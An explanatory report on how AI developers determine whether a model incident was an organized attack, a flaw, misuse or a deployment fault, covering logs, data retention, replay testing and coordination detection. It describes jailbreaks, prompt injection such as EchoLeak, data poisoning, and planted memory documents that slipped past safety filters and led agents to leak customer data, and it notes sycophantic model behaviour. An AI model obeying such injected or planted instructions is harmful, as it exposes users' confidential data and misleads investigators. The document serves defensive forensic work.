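# How AI developers establish whether a model incident was an organized attack

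## What could have caused a model incident, and what records can show it?

A model incident is an event in which an AI model's output, actions or unavailability causes or threatens harm and the developer has to find out why. The cause may be a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave, a training mistake, a configuration error or a server that returns the wrong data. Attribution is a reasoned judgment about what caused an incident or who was behind it. The term comes from computer security, where teams have made such judgments about break-ins for decades. Attribution is harder for AI models because they can do harm that looks malicious even when nobody has attacked them.

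In an invented case, a furniture shop runs a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from an AI developer. One Monday morning, the chatbot starts insulting customers. By lunchtime the shop has sixty complaints, screenshots are spreading on social media, and someone at the developer has to decide whether this is an attack.

Four competing explanations make different predictions about an incident in which a chatbot becomes abusive. In an organized attack, people or systems act together, under a shared plan or direction, to make the chatbot abusive. In organic misuse, users provoke the insults independently, even if they all copied the same trick from the same video. An intrinsic flaw is a fault in the model itself that produces the abuse without hostile input. A deployment fault is in the code, settings or servers around the model, or in the system prompt, the instructions an operator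 places before every conversation.

| Explanation | When the trouble starts | Who sees it | Whether it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized attack | When the attackers choose, often with no change on the developer's side | The attackers' own accounts, or the victims they picked | Stops when they stop or lose access, and may return from new accounts |
| Organic misuse | After the trick becomes public, growing with its audience | People who tried the trick | Continues until interest fades or the developer blocks the trick |
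| Intrinsic flaw | With a new model version, or on the first day if nobody noticed | Anyone whose ordinary request sets it off, in every product that uses the model | Returns with similar requests, though not every time |
| Deployment fault | With a change to instructions, code or servers | Users of one product, region or server, and nobody elsewhere | Continues until the operator reverses the change |

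None of these signs is decisive alone. Companies often release updates gradually, so a deployment fault can spread among users over several days, just as a new fashion in prompts would. When attackers probe a new model on the day of its release, the incident has the same timing as one caused by a flaw in the model. A flaw triggered only by a rare phrase can go unnoticed for months, until people read a news story and use the phrase in thousands of ordinary questions.

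*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two real incidents in which users would have seen a chatbot suddenly behave strangely. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt, which makes it a deployment fault. That classification identifies only where the fault lay, not who changed the prompt or why. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and found that the new version flattered its users. OpenAI hypothesized that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the flattery. This was an intrinsic flaw, and its cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had made all the changes.

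Investigators also cannot look up how often a chatbot that turned abusive had been under attack. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a large, community-built public collection, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. Its fields for attacker intent and type of failure are optional, and most reports leave them out. Many attacks also go unreported.

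### How causes combine

An attack usually exploits a flaw, so asking which of the two caused an incident is often a mistake. Ezell and colleagues borrow a method from aviation and other safety-critical fields and treat each incident as a chain of causes. The chain starts with system factors, which are the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the surrounding code. It continues with contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the material the model reads. It ends with what they call cognitive errors, which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. They use "cognitive" to describe behavior, without claiming that a model has a human-like mind.

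Attackers most often enter this chain through jailbreaks, prompt injections or data poisoning. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows it as if it came from the user. Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data to make the model misbehave.

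The type of attack greatly affects attribution. After a jailbreak, the account in the logs belongs to the attacker or to someone whose account the attacker borrowed or stole. After a prompt injection, it often belongs to the victim, and the attacker may never have had an account. Someone who poisoned the training data may have done so months before the first complaint, by posting content on a website that the developer later copied into the data.

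EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft, involved failures in both the model and the code around it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot, which had access to the inbox, could then reveal confidential information without the user clicking anything. The surrounding code failed to filter the email on the way in or the confidential information on the way out. The model either failed to tell the hidden instructions from a trusted request, or recognized them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not determine which happened, because the public advisories leave out the logs and reasoning records that would show it.

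The furniture shop's incident could also have several causes. Suppose a prankster hid an instruction in a product review and the chatbot followed it. Then the prankster attacked, the model failed to distinguish instructions from the text it was reading, and the shop had let its chatbot read unfiltered reviews. Each of these causes needs a different fix.

### Four separate questions

Someone who asks whether an incident was an attack may want to know what caused the model's behavior, whether people acted together, who they were, or who directed them.

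Suppose the shop's logs show that fifty of the sixty complainants typed the same odd sentence just before the insults began. This strongly suggests that a jailbreak caused the insults. It is little evidence of coordination, meaning joint action that independent choice and common outside influences do not explain, because fifty strangers could have watched the same video. If the investigators do find a group, they may know its members only by account names and payment cards. If they identify the people behind the cards, they still have to find out whether an employer, a client or a government gave the orders, and the evidence for that is usually outside the developer's systems.

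A coordinated group can also be involved in an incident without having caused the fault. A well-organized group, with members whom an investigator could name, might stumble on a flaw it did nothing to create and then flood social media with screenshots.

Even so, establishing the cause tends to come first. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that an AI system leaves over its life, that a malicious action by an AI system can be attributed to a person only through a link between the action and what caused it. They add that investigators still need new techniques for tasks such as tying a system's actions to a user's input.

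### What each record shows and how it misleads

The obvious place to start is with the prompts and outputs, which show what the user typed, what the model answered and, if the developer stored everything, what the model read in between. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, because different records help test different steps in the chain of causes. In their scheme, user prompts provide evidence only about causes in the context, and logs of the surrounding code only about causes in the system. The model's outputs and written reasoning provide evidence about every kind of cause.

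A conversation can look quite different from its parts. A cropped screenshot may leave out the lines where the user asked the model for insults. Hostile requests can also look innocent individually. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each read like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. An investigator who saw only the successful variation would take it for a lucky guess. Identical wording suggests that the text came from a common source, but it doesn't show whether the senders had a common plan.

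Account and payment data include names, email addresses, sign-up dates, card details and bills. Staeves and colleagues note that odd patterns in usage and billing records can be an early sign of misuse, and that these records may be the only evidence left when investigators can't access the model itself. Account and payment data identify whoever opened or paid for an account, but that may not be the person who used it, because cards can be stolen, names can be false, and a whole office may share one login.

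Network and device data, such as internet addresses, browser settings and approximate location, can show that two accounts used the same connection or the same machine. But a university or a mobile network can put thousands of unrelated people behind one address, and a commercial privacy service can make one person seem to be in ten countries. Security analysts call a trace an indicator of compromise when it is specific enough for others to recognize the same activity by it, as a web address or a file's digital fingerprint can be. Krawczyk and colleagues argue that conventional indicators do not capture the risks peculiar to AI systems and that analysts need new types.

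The timing of complaints is easy to collect, but it is also easy to read too much into it. The shop received its first complaint on Monday, but the chatbot may have first insulted a customer on Saturday night, when few people buy furniture. The surge in complaints at lunchtime may have come more from a popular screenshot than from the chatbot itself. To find out when the incident really began, Staeves and colleagues would look at test results, audits, user feedback, backups and version histories, all of which investigators can analyze with established methods.

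The history of versions and settings shows what changed and when. If a shop employee rewrote the system prompt on Sunday evening, that is the first lead to follow. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to log every change to training data, feedback, training methods and surrounding code. But a busy developer changes something nearly every day, so some change will precede almost any incident. Timing is therefore weak evidence unless restoring the old version also stops the trouble, which is why investigators run replay tests. Because the shop rents its model, the developer may also have updated it without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, identify a missing safeguard they call model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped record that would tie a given behavior to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents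 that produced it. Without one, an outsider who examines the model in March cannot be sure that it is the model that misbehaved in February.

Ordinary documents often help an inquiry more than the model does. Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with policies, audits and version histories and to treat the model as a last resort, because no reliable method exists for analyzing it. They applied their catalogue to the American investigation of a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Of the 30 AI-related items they found in the public file, 26 belonged under governance and quality assurance, and most of those were plain policies and procedures. One car crash is weak support for a general rule, but the reason behind the advice is stronger. Investigators can rarely tell from a model's behavior alone whether someone introduced a trait deliberately or it emerged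 by accident, because a training mishap and a successful poisoning can produce much the same model.

### The logs of an agent

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or browsing websites. Its log of actions should be the best record because it pairs each command with its result. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined how far this holds for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared consecutive copies to see which files had changed. The richest source was the session transcripts, which contain the user's messages, the agent's tool calls with their results, and whatever reasoning the model's provider chose to return.

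Several features of these files could mislead an investigator. When the main agent gives a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript records the instruction under the role "user", although no person wrote it. OpenClaw deletes running logs older than 24 hours. Those logs are one of the few checks on the transcripts, because a tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. OpenClaw also keeps no lasting copy of the full input the model had when it chose an action. The providers of models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries of the models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and Gruber and Hilgert cite studies in which models often failed to mention the cues that had influenced their answers.

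The same request can leave different traces. When a user asks for a reminder, OpenClaw might create a scheduled job or edit a text file of periodic tasks. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, but the agent's notes and choice of tools varied. Different traces on two machines are therefore weak evidence that different operators were involved. The experiment covered only one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, but the variation comes from the model and its changing context, which other agents also have. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting every action by origin: the user ordered it, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous order, the agent started it unprompted, or the origin is unclear.

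### Records that are missing

Developers keep much of this evidence only briefly. OpenAI monitors business use of its models with logs that it keeps for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law requires it or where it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, except when it needs them to enforce its usage policy. Because of these exceptions, the records that remain after the first month are largely those that a person or an automatic filter had already flagged as suspicious, and the ordinary traffic that an investigator would want for comparison is gone.

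When a customer is approved for a zero-retention agreement, the developer does not store their prompts or the model's replies. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which automatically flag harmful content, and OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as separate from customer content. The developer may therefore know which account triggered a classifier, and when, without having the text of the conversation.

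In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI adopted different policies on data retention. From June 9, Anthropic required at least 30 days' retention for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on every platform that offers them, reasoning that espionage or extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. The rule now also covers the 5.2 versions, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers who use Fable models in internal business applications. The option is meant to last until those customers move to a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, in which automatic systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI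 previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the difference as a point of rivalry between the companies.

The practical difference for an investigation is who holds the evidence. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the customer can read the flagged conversations and decide whether to share them. That works well when the customer is the victim of a rogue employee or a stolen password, but badly when the customer is the suspect. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer on particular models when it needs to investigate severe risks, but it promises to notify the customer in writing first.

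Cloud companies split the record further, because many businesses reach a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft and never deal with its developer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that on Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider processes the data and applies its own retention rules. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, an answer on Microsoft's help forum, Microsoft employee Singh (2025) wrote that prompts to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud were stored for up to 30 days and that OpenAI could not see them. A group that spread its requests across a developer's own service and three clouds could leave each of the four companies with a partial record that was not alarming on its own.

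Traffic from resellers is even harder to interpret. A reseller sells access to a model through accounts that it controls. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) explains that the trade exists because developers block some regions and set prices that suit companies better than students or individual researchers. Many customers only want a cheaper chatbot, but others want to hide their activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. According to Anthropic's account, as reported by The Hacker News (2026), the campaigns relied on commercial resellers, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with other requests. A developer can therefore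 mistake a reseller's many unrelated customers for a single operator, or miss a single operator whose requests are spread across many accounts.

When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no log. With agents such as OpenClaw, the provider of the hosted model receives the prompts, but the record of what the agent did is stored on the user's disk.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun arrange all these kinds of evidence by how fast they disappear. The working memory of the chips that run the model is lost first, during a request or between requests. The assembled text that the model read is lost when the request ends, unless somebody logged it. Ordinary logs last if they exist, and document stores last but keep changing. The model's weights (the numbers it learned) and its training data last longest. The evidence that lasts longest is often the evidence that could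 best explain the cause, but usually the developer holds it and the people who first noticed the harm can't get it. The EU's AI Act helps a little by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically, though a furniture shop's chatbot would not normally count as high-risk.

### What the investigator can reach

An investigator's access to the system therefore limits what they can conclude. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. Full (white-box) access covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. Partial (grey-box) access covers a deployment's logs, prompts, documents and tool records, but not the model's internals. Output-only (black-box) access covers only the inputs, the outputs and anything else an outsider can observe.

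They work through an invented incident in which a financial firm's assistant begins, over several weeks, to steer clients toward a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorized transaction. The possible causes include poisoned training examples, a corrupted entry in the firm's document store, a prompt injection, a model update and a weak check on transactions. They insist that the list of causes for any incident should also include the possibility that nobody attacked the model and it did harm while working as built.

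The firm, which has partial access, replays the suspicious document and finds that the document alone does not reproduce the steering. It also confirms from its logs that the transaction checks ran as configured. These results rule out some causes and support a finding of medium confidence. The developer, which has full access, traces the behavior to poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data (fine-tuning is a last round of training for a particular use) and reports high confidence. A regulator with output-only access can test a substitute model to show that the harmful behavior was systematic, but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the inputs people gave it. The regulator then learns that the developer has already updated the original model, and its confidence is low.

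The grades illustrate an argument, and nobody has yet tested the scheme on a set of real investigations. The developer's high confidence applies only to the claim that poisoned examples caused the steering. Investigators will not learn from the weights who planted the examples, whether that person had help, or who paid for the work. A billing record may be more useful than the model for answering those questions.

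Real access also does not fit neatly into three levels, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge. In the furniture shop case, the developer has the weights and the training data, but may have none of Monday's conversations if the shop signed a zero-retention agreement. The shop may have the conversations, the system prompt and the product reviews that its chatbot read, but no way to examine the model. A journalist with only a folder of screenshots can accurately report that the chatbot insulted people, but cannot tell from them whether anyone made it do so.

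## How do investigators test whether the model or its deployment was at fault?

To find out why the furniture shop's chatbot insulted people, investigators have to try to make it happen again. They preserve the system as it was during the incident, then run the recorded inputs and, for comparison, neutral inputs on both that version and an earlier one. Then they compare the time the insults began with the log of changes.

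Investigators should preserve evidence first because repairs destroy it. If an engineer rewrites the system prompt and nobody has saved the old one, investigators can't reproduce the conditions of the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want investigators who hold the model to save its weights and training data with digital fingerprints, which reveal any later alteration. A company that only rents the model should copy its own logs and document store and freeze its settings. An outsider can save only transcripts, timestamps and the version name, which don't protect against an unannounced update to the model.

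A copy of an agent's saved state can seem exact and still leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated agent task at 24 points, restored each copy and compared what happened next with the original run. A fixed script replaced the model, and its tools failed at random. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. The copies lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls would fail. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched. Comparing copies with one another would not have exposed the error, because the five copies of each state always agreed. Since no model took part, the experiment does not show how much such errors would change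 a model's behavior.

The recorded inputs include everything the model read, such as the system prompt, the product reviews and the customer's messages. The labels showing where each piece of text came from can also affect the model's response. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which changing only the apparent source of a wrong claim, from the model's own reasoning to a user, tool or memory, raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. A replay that pastes a product review into the customer's message therefore doesn't test the model under the original conditions.

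Neutral inputs should match the originals in length, language and topic but leave out whatever looks suspicious. For the shop, they would be ordinary questions about sofas and delivery dates. Without them, investigators can't tell whether the chatbot insults everybody or only people who type one odd sentence.

### Why one replay is not enough

Language models usually choose each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce an insult once and an apology the next time. Turning this randomness off does not make the answers fully repeatable. According to the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), this is because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the result.

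Engineers can remove this effect, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for fully repeatable output, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. A developer might accept the slowdown during an investigation. But if the fault appears only at certain batch sizes, a replay that removes the effect of batch size may also remove the fault.

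Investigators therefore run each test many times and compare how often it fails. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this to agents by rerunning a chosen step and measuring how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, substitutes a corrected action and lets the agent continue five times. As a placebo, it also lets the agent continue five times from the original action, and it credits the correction only with the difference between the two sets of runs.

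Canale and Soulis's preparatory tests show how unstable a single run can be. They began with 65 recorded successes and kept the 41 in which the agent succeeded again in at least four of five replays. Of 78 failures that had already recurred in fresh attempts, they kept the 62 in which the agent recovered in no more than one of five replays. Investigators can't discard unstable cases as benchmark developers can, because they have to explain the incident that happened.

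### Comparing two versions and two kinds of input

Suppose the developer updated the shop's model on Sunday evening. The team runs the original and neutral inputs 200 times each on the new version, and again on the old one. The table shows the share of runs that ended in insults for two invented results.

| Result | New version, original inputs | New version, neutral inputs | Old version, original inputs | Old version, neutral inputs |
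|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 60% | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Older weakness | 60% | 1% | 58% | 1% |

In the faulty-update result, the new version insults most people whatever they type, while the old one insults almost nobody. Their insult rates on the original inputs differ by 57 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation and the update is the likely cause. The 5-point gap between original and neutral inputs on the new version has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it may be due to chance.

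In the older-weakness result, the insults depend mainly on the inputs. These inputs trigger insults about as often on the old version as on the new one, so the weakness existed before Sunday. The 2-point gap between versions has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the update could still have made the problem modestly worse. If the team had run the original inputs only once on each version, there was a 25% chance (0.60 × 0.42) that the new version would produce an insult and the old one would not, which would have misled the team into blaming the update.

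These margins treat the runs as independent. If the team replays four complaints fifty times each, it learns a lot about those four but much less about the other 56.

Finding an older weakness does not show that anyone coordinated, because replaying the prompts would give the same 60% rate whether one group or fifty strangers had written them. Hostility also remains possible if the cause was a faulty update, since a disgruntled employee could have sabotaged it.

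Results can also fall between these two. If the new version fails on 60% of original inputs and every other rate is around 1%, the update introduced a weakness that only certain inputs trigger, so the update and the inputs are both causes.

An update often includes a new model, a new system prompt and new code. To find out which one caused the problem, the team has to change one at a time, for example by running the old model with the new prompt and the new model with the old prompt. If the insults appear only with the new prompt, whichever model is running, the shop has a deployment fault. If they appear with the new model under every reasonable prompt, the flaw is probably in the model.

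Anthropic used a finer version of this test in April 2026, after users had complained for weeks about its programming tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One new instruction told the model to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Using a broader set of tests than the company had run before release, the engineers linked this instruction to a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

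### Faults that are hard to replay

That instruction was only one of three causes. Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 and, on March 26, introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that no single entry in the change log could explain.

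The March 26 bug was especially hard to reproduce inside the company because it appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and because two unrelated experiments interfered. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and afterwards promised that more of its staff would use the exact version customers use.

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping infrastructure bugs and said that the company never lowers quality to cope with demand.

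On August 5, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could read longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had persistent trouble while others had none.

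Two more bugs appeared in late August. A wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. New code for choosing words exposed an old fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, which sometimes made the model drop the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

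Replaying a prompt may not reproduce a real fault. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Replays can also miss a fault because it is rare. If each of 200 replays had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the chance that none of them went there would be about one in five. A replay sent straight to a correctly configured server would never reproduce the error.

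Anthropic's routine evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they lacked enough inputs to replay. The company had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its servers. When complaints jumped on August 29, it did not immediately see the link to that day's load-balancing change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company describing the reports as a "confusing mix".

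A flaw in the weights would have appeared on every platform, so the differences between platforms are good evidence that the models themselves were sound. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two bugs did not affect either platform.

Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the other two changes. It confirmed that the compiler bug had affected Haiku 3.5, but it could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic also expanded its account as it investigated. On September 9, its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two bugs. On September 12, the page added Opus 3 to the affected models, and the September 17 postmortem described three bugs.

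### Poisoned training data

Comparing model versions can miss harmful material that both versions read. If somebody planted an instruction in a shop's product reviews, the old model is as likely to read it as the new one. Investigators then have to vary the material as well as the version.

The most direct way to test whether training data caused the behavior would be to retrain the model without the suspect examples and see whether the behavior disappears. This is usually too expensive for a large model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list cheaper methods for investigators with full access. Investigators can estimate how much particular examples contributed to an output, compare the weights before and after a round of training, examine the model's internal activity, or look for a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. The size of modern models and a shortage of tools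 limit all of these methods.

Sometimes no particular example is to blame. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explained why its models had begun using so many goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit could not be tied to a specific change, as most bugs can, but OpenAI eventually traced much of it to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded such metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

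The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit elsewhere, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training when OpenAI found the cause, and it also tended to mention goblins. An investigator who traced one of those mentions back to the training data might have found many harmless-looking answers and missed the reward that had produced them. If the habit had been more harmful, the investigator could have mistaken those answers for data poisoning.

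### Planted documents and the Misattribution Gap

Retrieved documents and stored memory are easier to test than training data, because investigators can delete an entry and run the system again. Without this test, they may blame the model for behavior that a document or memory entry caused. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (May 2026) named this error the Misattribution Gap.

Researchers built a system of three agents that retrieved policies, summarized them and wrote reports for executives, all using one shared document store. They planted one forgery, written like a company compliance policy, among 90 genuine documents. It led the agents to include forbidden details, such as customer numbers, in their reports. The store kept no record of where documents came from. The researchers tried 70 forgeries this way, and two safety filters, one of them trained specifically to catch poisoned memory, let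 every one through.

Ahad and colleagues then took 64 cases in which a planted document had caused harm and applied three methods from Who&When, an earlier benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure and when. A method that searches the log by repeated halving attributed all 64 cases to model misalignment, meaning bad behavior learned in training. A step-by-step method returned "memory ambiguous" every time, which the researchers counted as wrong. A method that takes the whole log at once attributed 32 cases to memory, the correct answer, and 32 to the model, for an accuracy of 0.500. The baseline was 0.535, the accuracy Who&When reported on ordinary agent failures.

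Ahad and colleagues conclude that planted memory is harder to trace than ordinary misbehavior, but a score of 0.500 against a baseline of 0.535 is poor evidence for that. The gap amounts to about two cases in 64, and the baseline comes from different failures and a different question. Random guessing between two answers would also score about 0.500. The halving method's 64 wrong answers are more striking, but the test included no case in which the model was at fault, so the results do not establish whether the method confuses the two causes or blames the model every time.

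The halving method only reads the log, although the paper calls it "log-counterfactual". Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim about what caused an agent's behavior needs either a replay with the supposed cause removed or changed, or an estimation method that such replays have validated.

Ahad and colleagues also offer a theorem that a misaligned agent with clean memory could have produced any series of session logs that came from an agent with poisoned memory. In their proof, they replace the forgery in memory with harmless filler and suppose that someone has trained the agents to break the rule just as often without the forgery. They then assume that nothing in the logs distinguishes the forgery from the filler, because the forgery looks like a policy and the filters passed it. Under that assumption, nobody can tell from the logs whether poisoned memory or misalignment was the cause.

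The assumption is doubtful. By the paper's definition, the logs include the retrieved text, and many of the forgeries contained open requests for the forbidden detail. In 59 of 65 cases, the main test model cited the forgery as its authority in its written reasoning. A careful reader of those records would have had a good lead. Some forgeries did not mention the forbidden detail, though, and would have been harder to spot.

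Ahad and colleagues extend their conclusion to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Their proof doesn't support this extension, because testers who ran both agents with clean memories would see the misaligned agent keep breaking the rule and the other agent largely stop.

The paper's own method, Counterfactual Composition Testing, intervenes by removing stored documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and rerunning the system several times after each removal. The first removal that stops the harm identifies the cause. The test found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. A rival tool that inspects the content of documents found none of the planted documents. In the three missed cases, one model kept producing patient identifiers after the removal because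 it inferred them from medical vocabulary in earlier reports.

Those scores may be somewhat inflated. The researchers adjusted their experiment over six rounds and reported only the last, which was the first to meet all their targets. Two of the earlier rounds had produced a false alarm. An attacker could also spread the instruction over several documents, so that removing any one would not stop the harm. Investigators would then have to test combinations of documents, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each document added to the store.

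The main experiments used one agent framework, one kind of document store and five fairly small open models. In a pilot on a second framework, four of five forgeries worked without modification, which suggests that the attack is not specific to the original setup. The 64 wrong verdicts are harder to generalize from because they came from one automatic method, not from human investigators with access to the document store. Ahad and colleagues also cite a Microsoft finding that 31 companies were planting text in the memory of AI assistants, but later wrongly describe those companies as organizations trapped in a cycle of needless retraining.

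## How do they tell a coordinated network from many people doing the same thing?

Investigators cannot tell from replay tests whether the fifty furniture-shop complainants who typed the same odd sentence acted together, so they have to compare the accounts with one another and with those of ordinary customers. Social media companies developed methods for this because they had to distinguish propaganda networks from people who sincerely held the same opinion.

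### Judging behavior instead of opinions

Facebook looked for deception and ignored the opinions expressed. Gleicher (2019), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most posts from manipulation campaigns were not provably false and would have been acceptable from authentic users. He objected to organizers hiding who they were, making themselves look more popular than they were, or evading the company's enforcement.

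Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines inauthentic behavior as deception by a network of accounts, pages or groups controlled by the same person or people, who want to mislead Meta or its users or to evade enforcement. Meta calls it coordinated inauthentic behavior when it is particularly sophisticated, false identities are central to it, and the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". The policy applies whatever the content or ideology. An earlier version also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate.

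Under this definition, coordination alone breaks no rule. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who calls coordinated social media work by supporters "a routine campaign practice". It also reports that Facebook distrusts content as a signal because deceptive campaigns reuse real people's posts and real people unwittingly share posts that campaigns created.

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) separates three aspects of disinformation that people often treat as one. Manipulative actors knowingly run covert campaigns. Deceptive behavior includes techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts and paid engagement. Harmful content is the material itself, the only one of the three that every user can see. François observed that public debate in the United States had concentrated on actors, technology companies on behavior,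 and governments on content.

The answers can come years apart. In one of her examples, Twitter accounts that seemed unconnected spread news of a chemical accident in Louisiana on September 11, 2014. Officials soon established that the story was a hoax, which settled the question of content. Later it became clear that the accounts had worked together to imitate a local panic. It took several more years for the platforms and the American government to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory", had run them. Identifying who is behind a campaign is often the hardest step because, as the Weizenbaum Institute reports, the people who want such campaigns usually hire somebody else to carry them out.

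AI developers can borrow the emphasis on behavior, but a private conversation with a chatbot has no audience to mislead. They can instead look for attempts to deceive the developer, such as false sign-up details, stolen cards, or new accounts that replace banned ones. These are evidence of bad faith, but they don't show whether several people were acting together, because one person can open many accounts with false details.

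The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree" and that defining them involves value judgments, as quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020). Her point applies to the shop too. Fifty strangers who copied a video did not coordinate, and fifty employees who followed a schedule did, but fifty members of a chat group who encouraged one another fall somewhere in between, and a similarity score doesn't show where to draw the line.

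### Linking accounts step by step

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for finding accounts that behave too much alike. Investigators first guess which traits a hidden group would share. These can be content, such as words, links and images; activity, such as the times of posts; or identity, such as names, profile pictures and account creation dates. An AI developer might choose prompts, hours of use and payment details. Investigators then set aside accounts with too little activity to compare.

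Next they give rare traits more weight than common ones. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) weights each trait by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that share the trait. Among 10,000 accounts, a prompt that 5,000 of them sent gets a weight of 1.1, and one that only ten sent gets 6.9.

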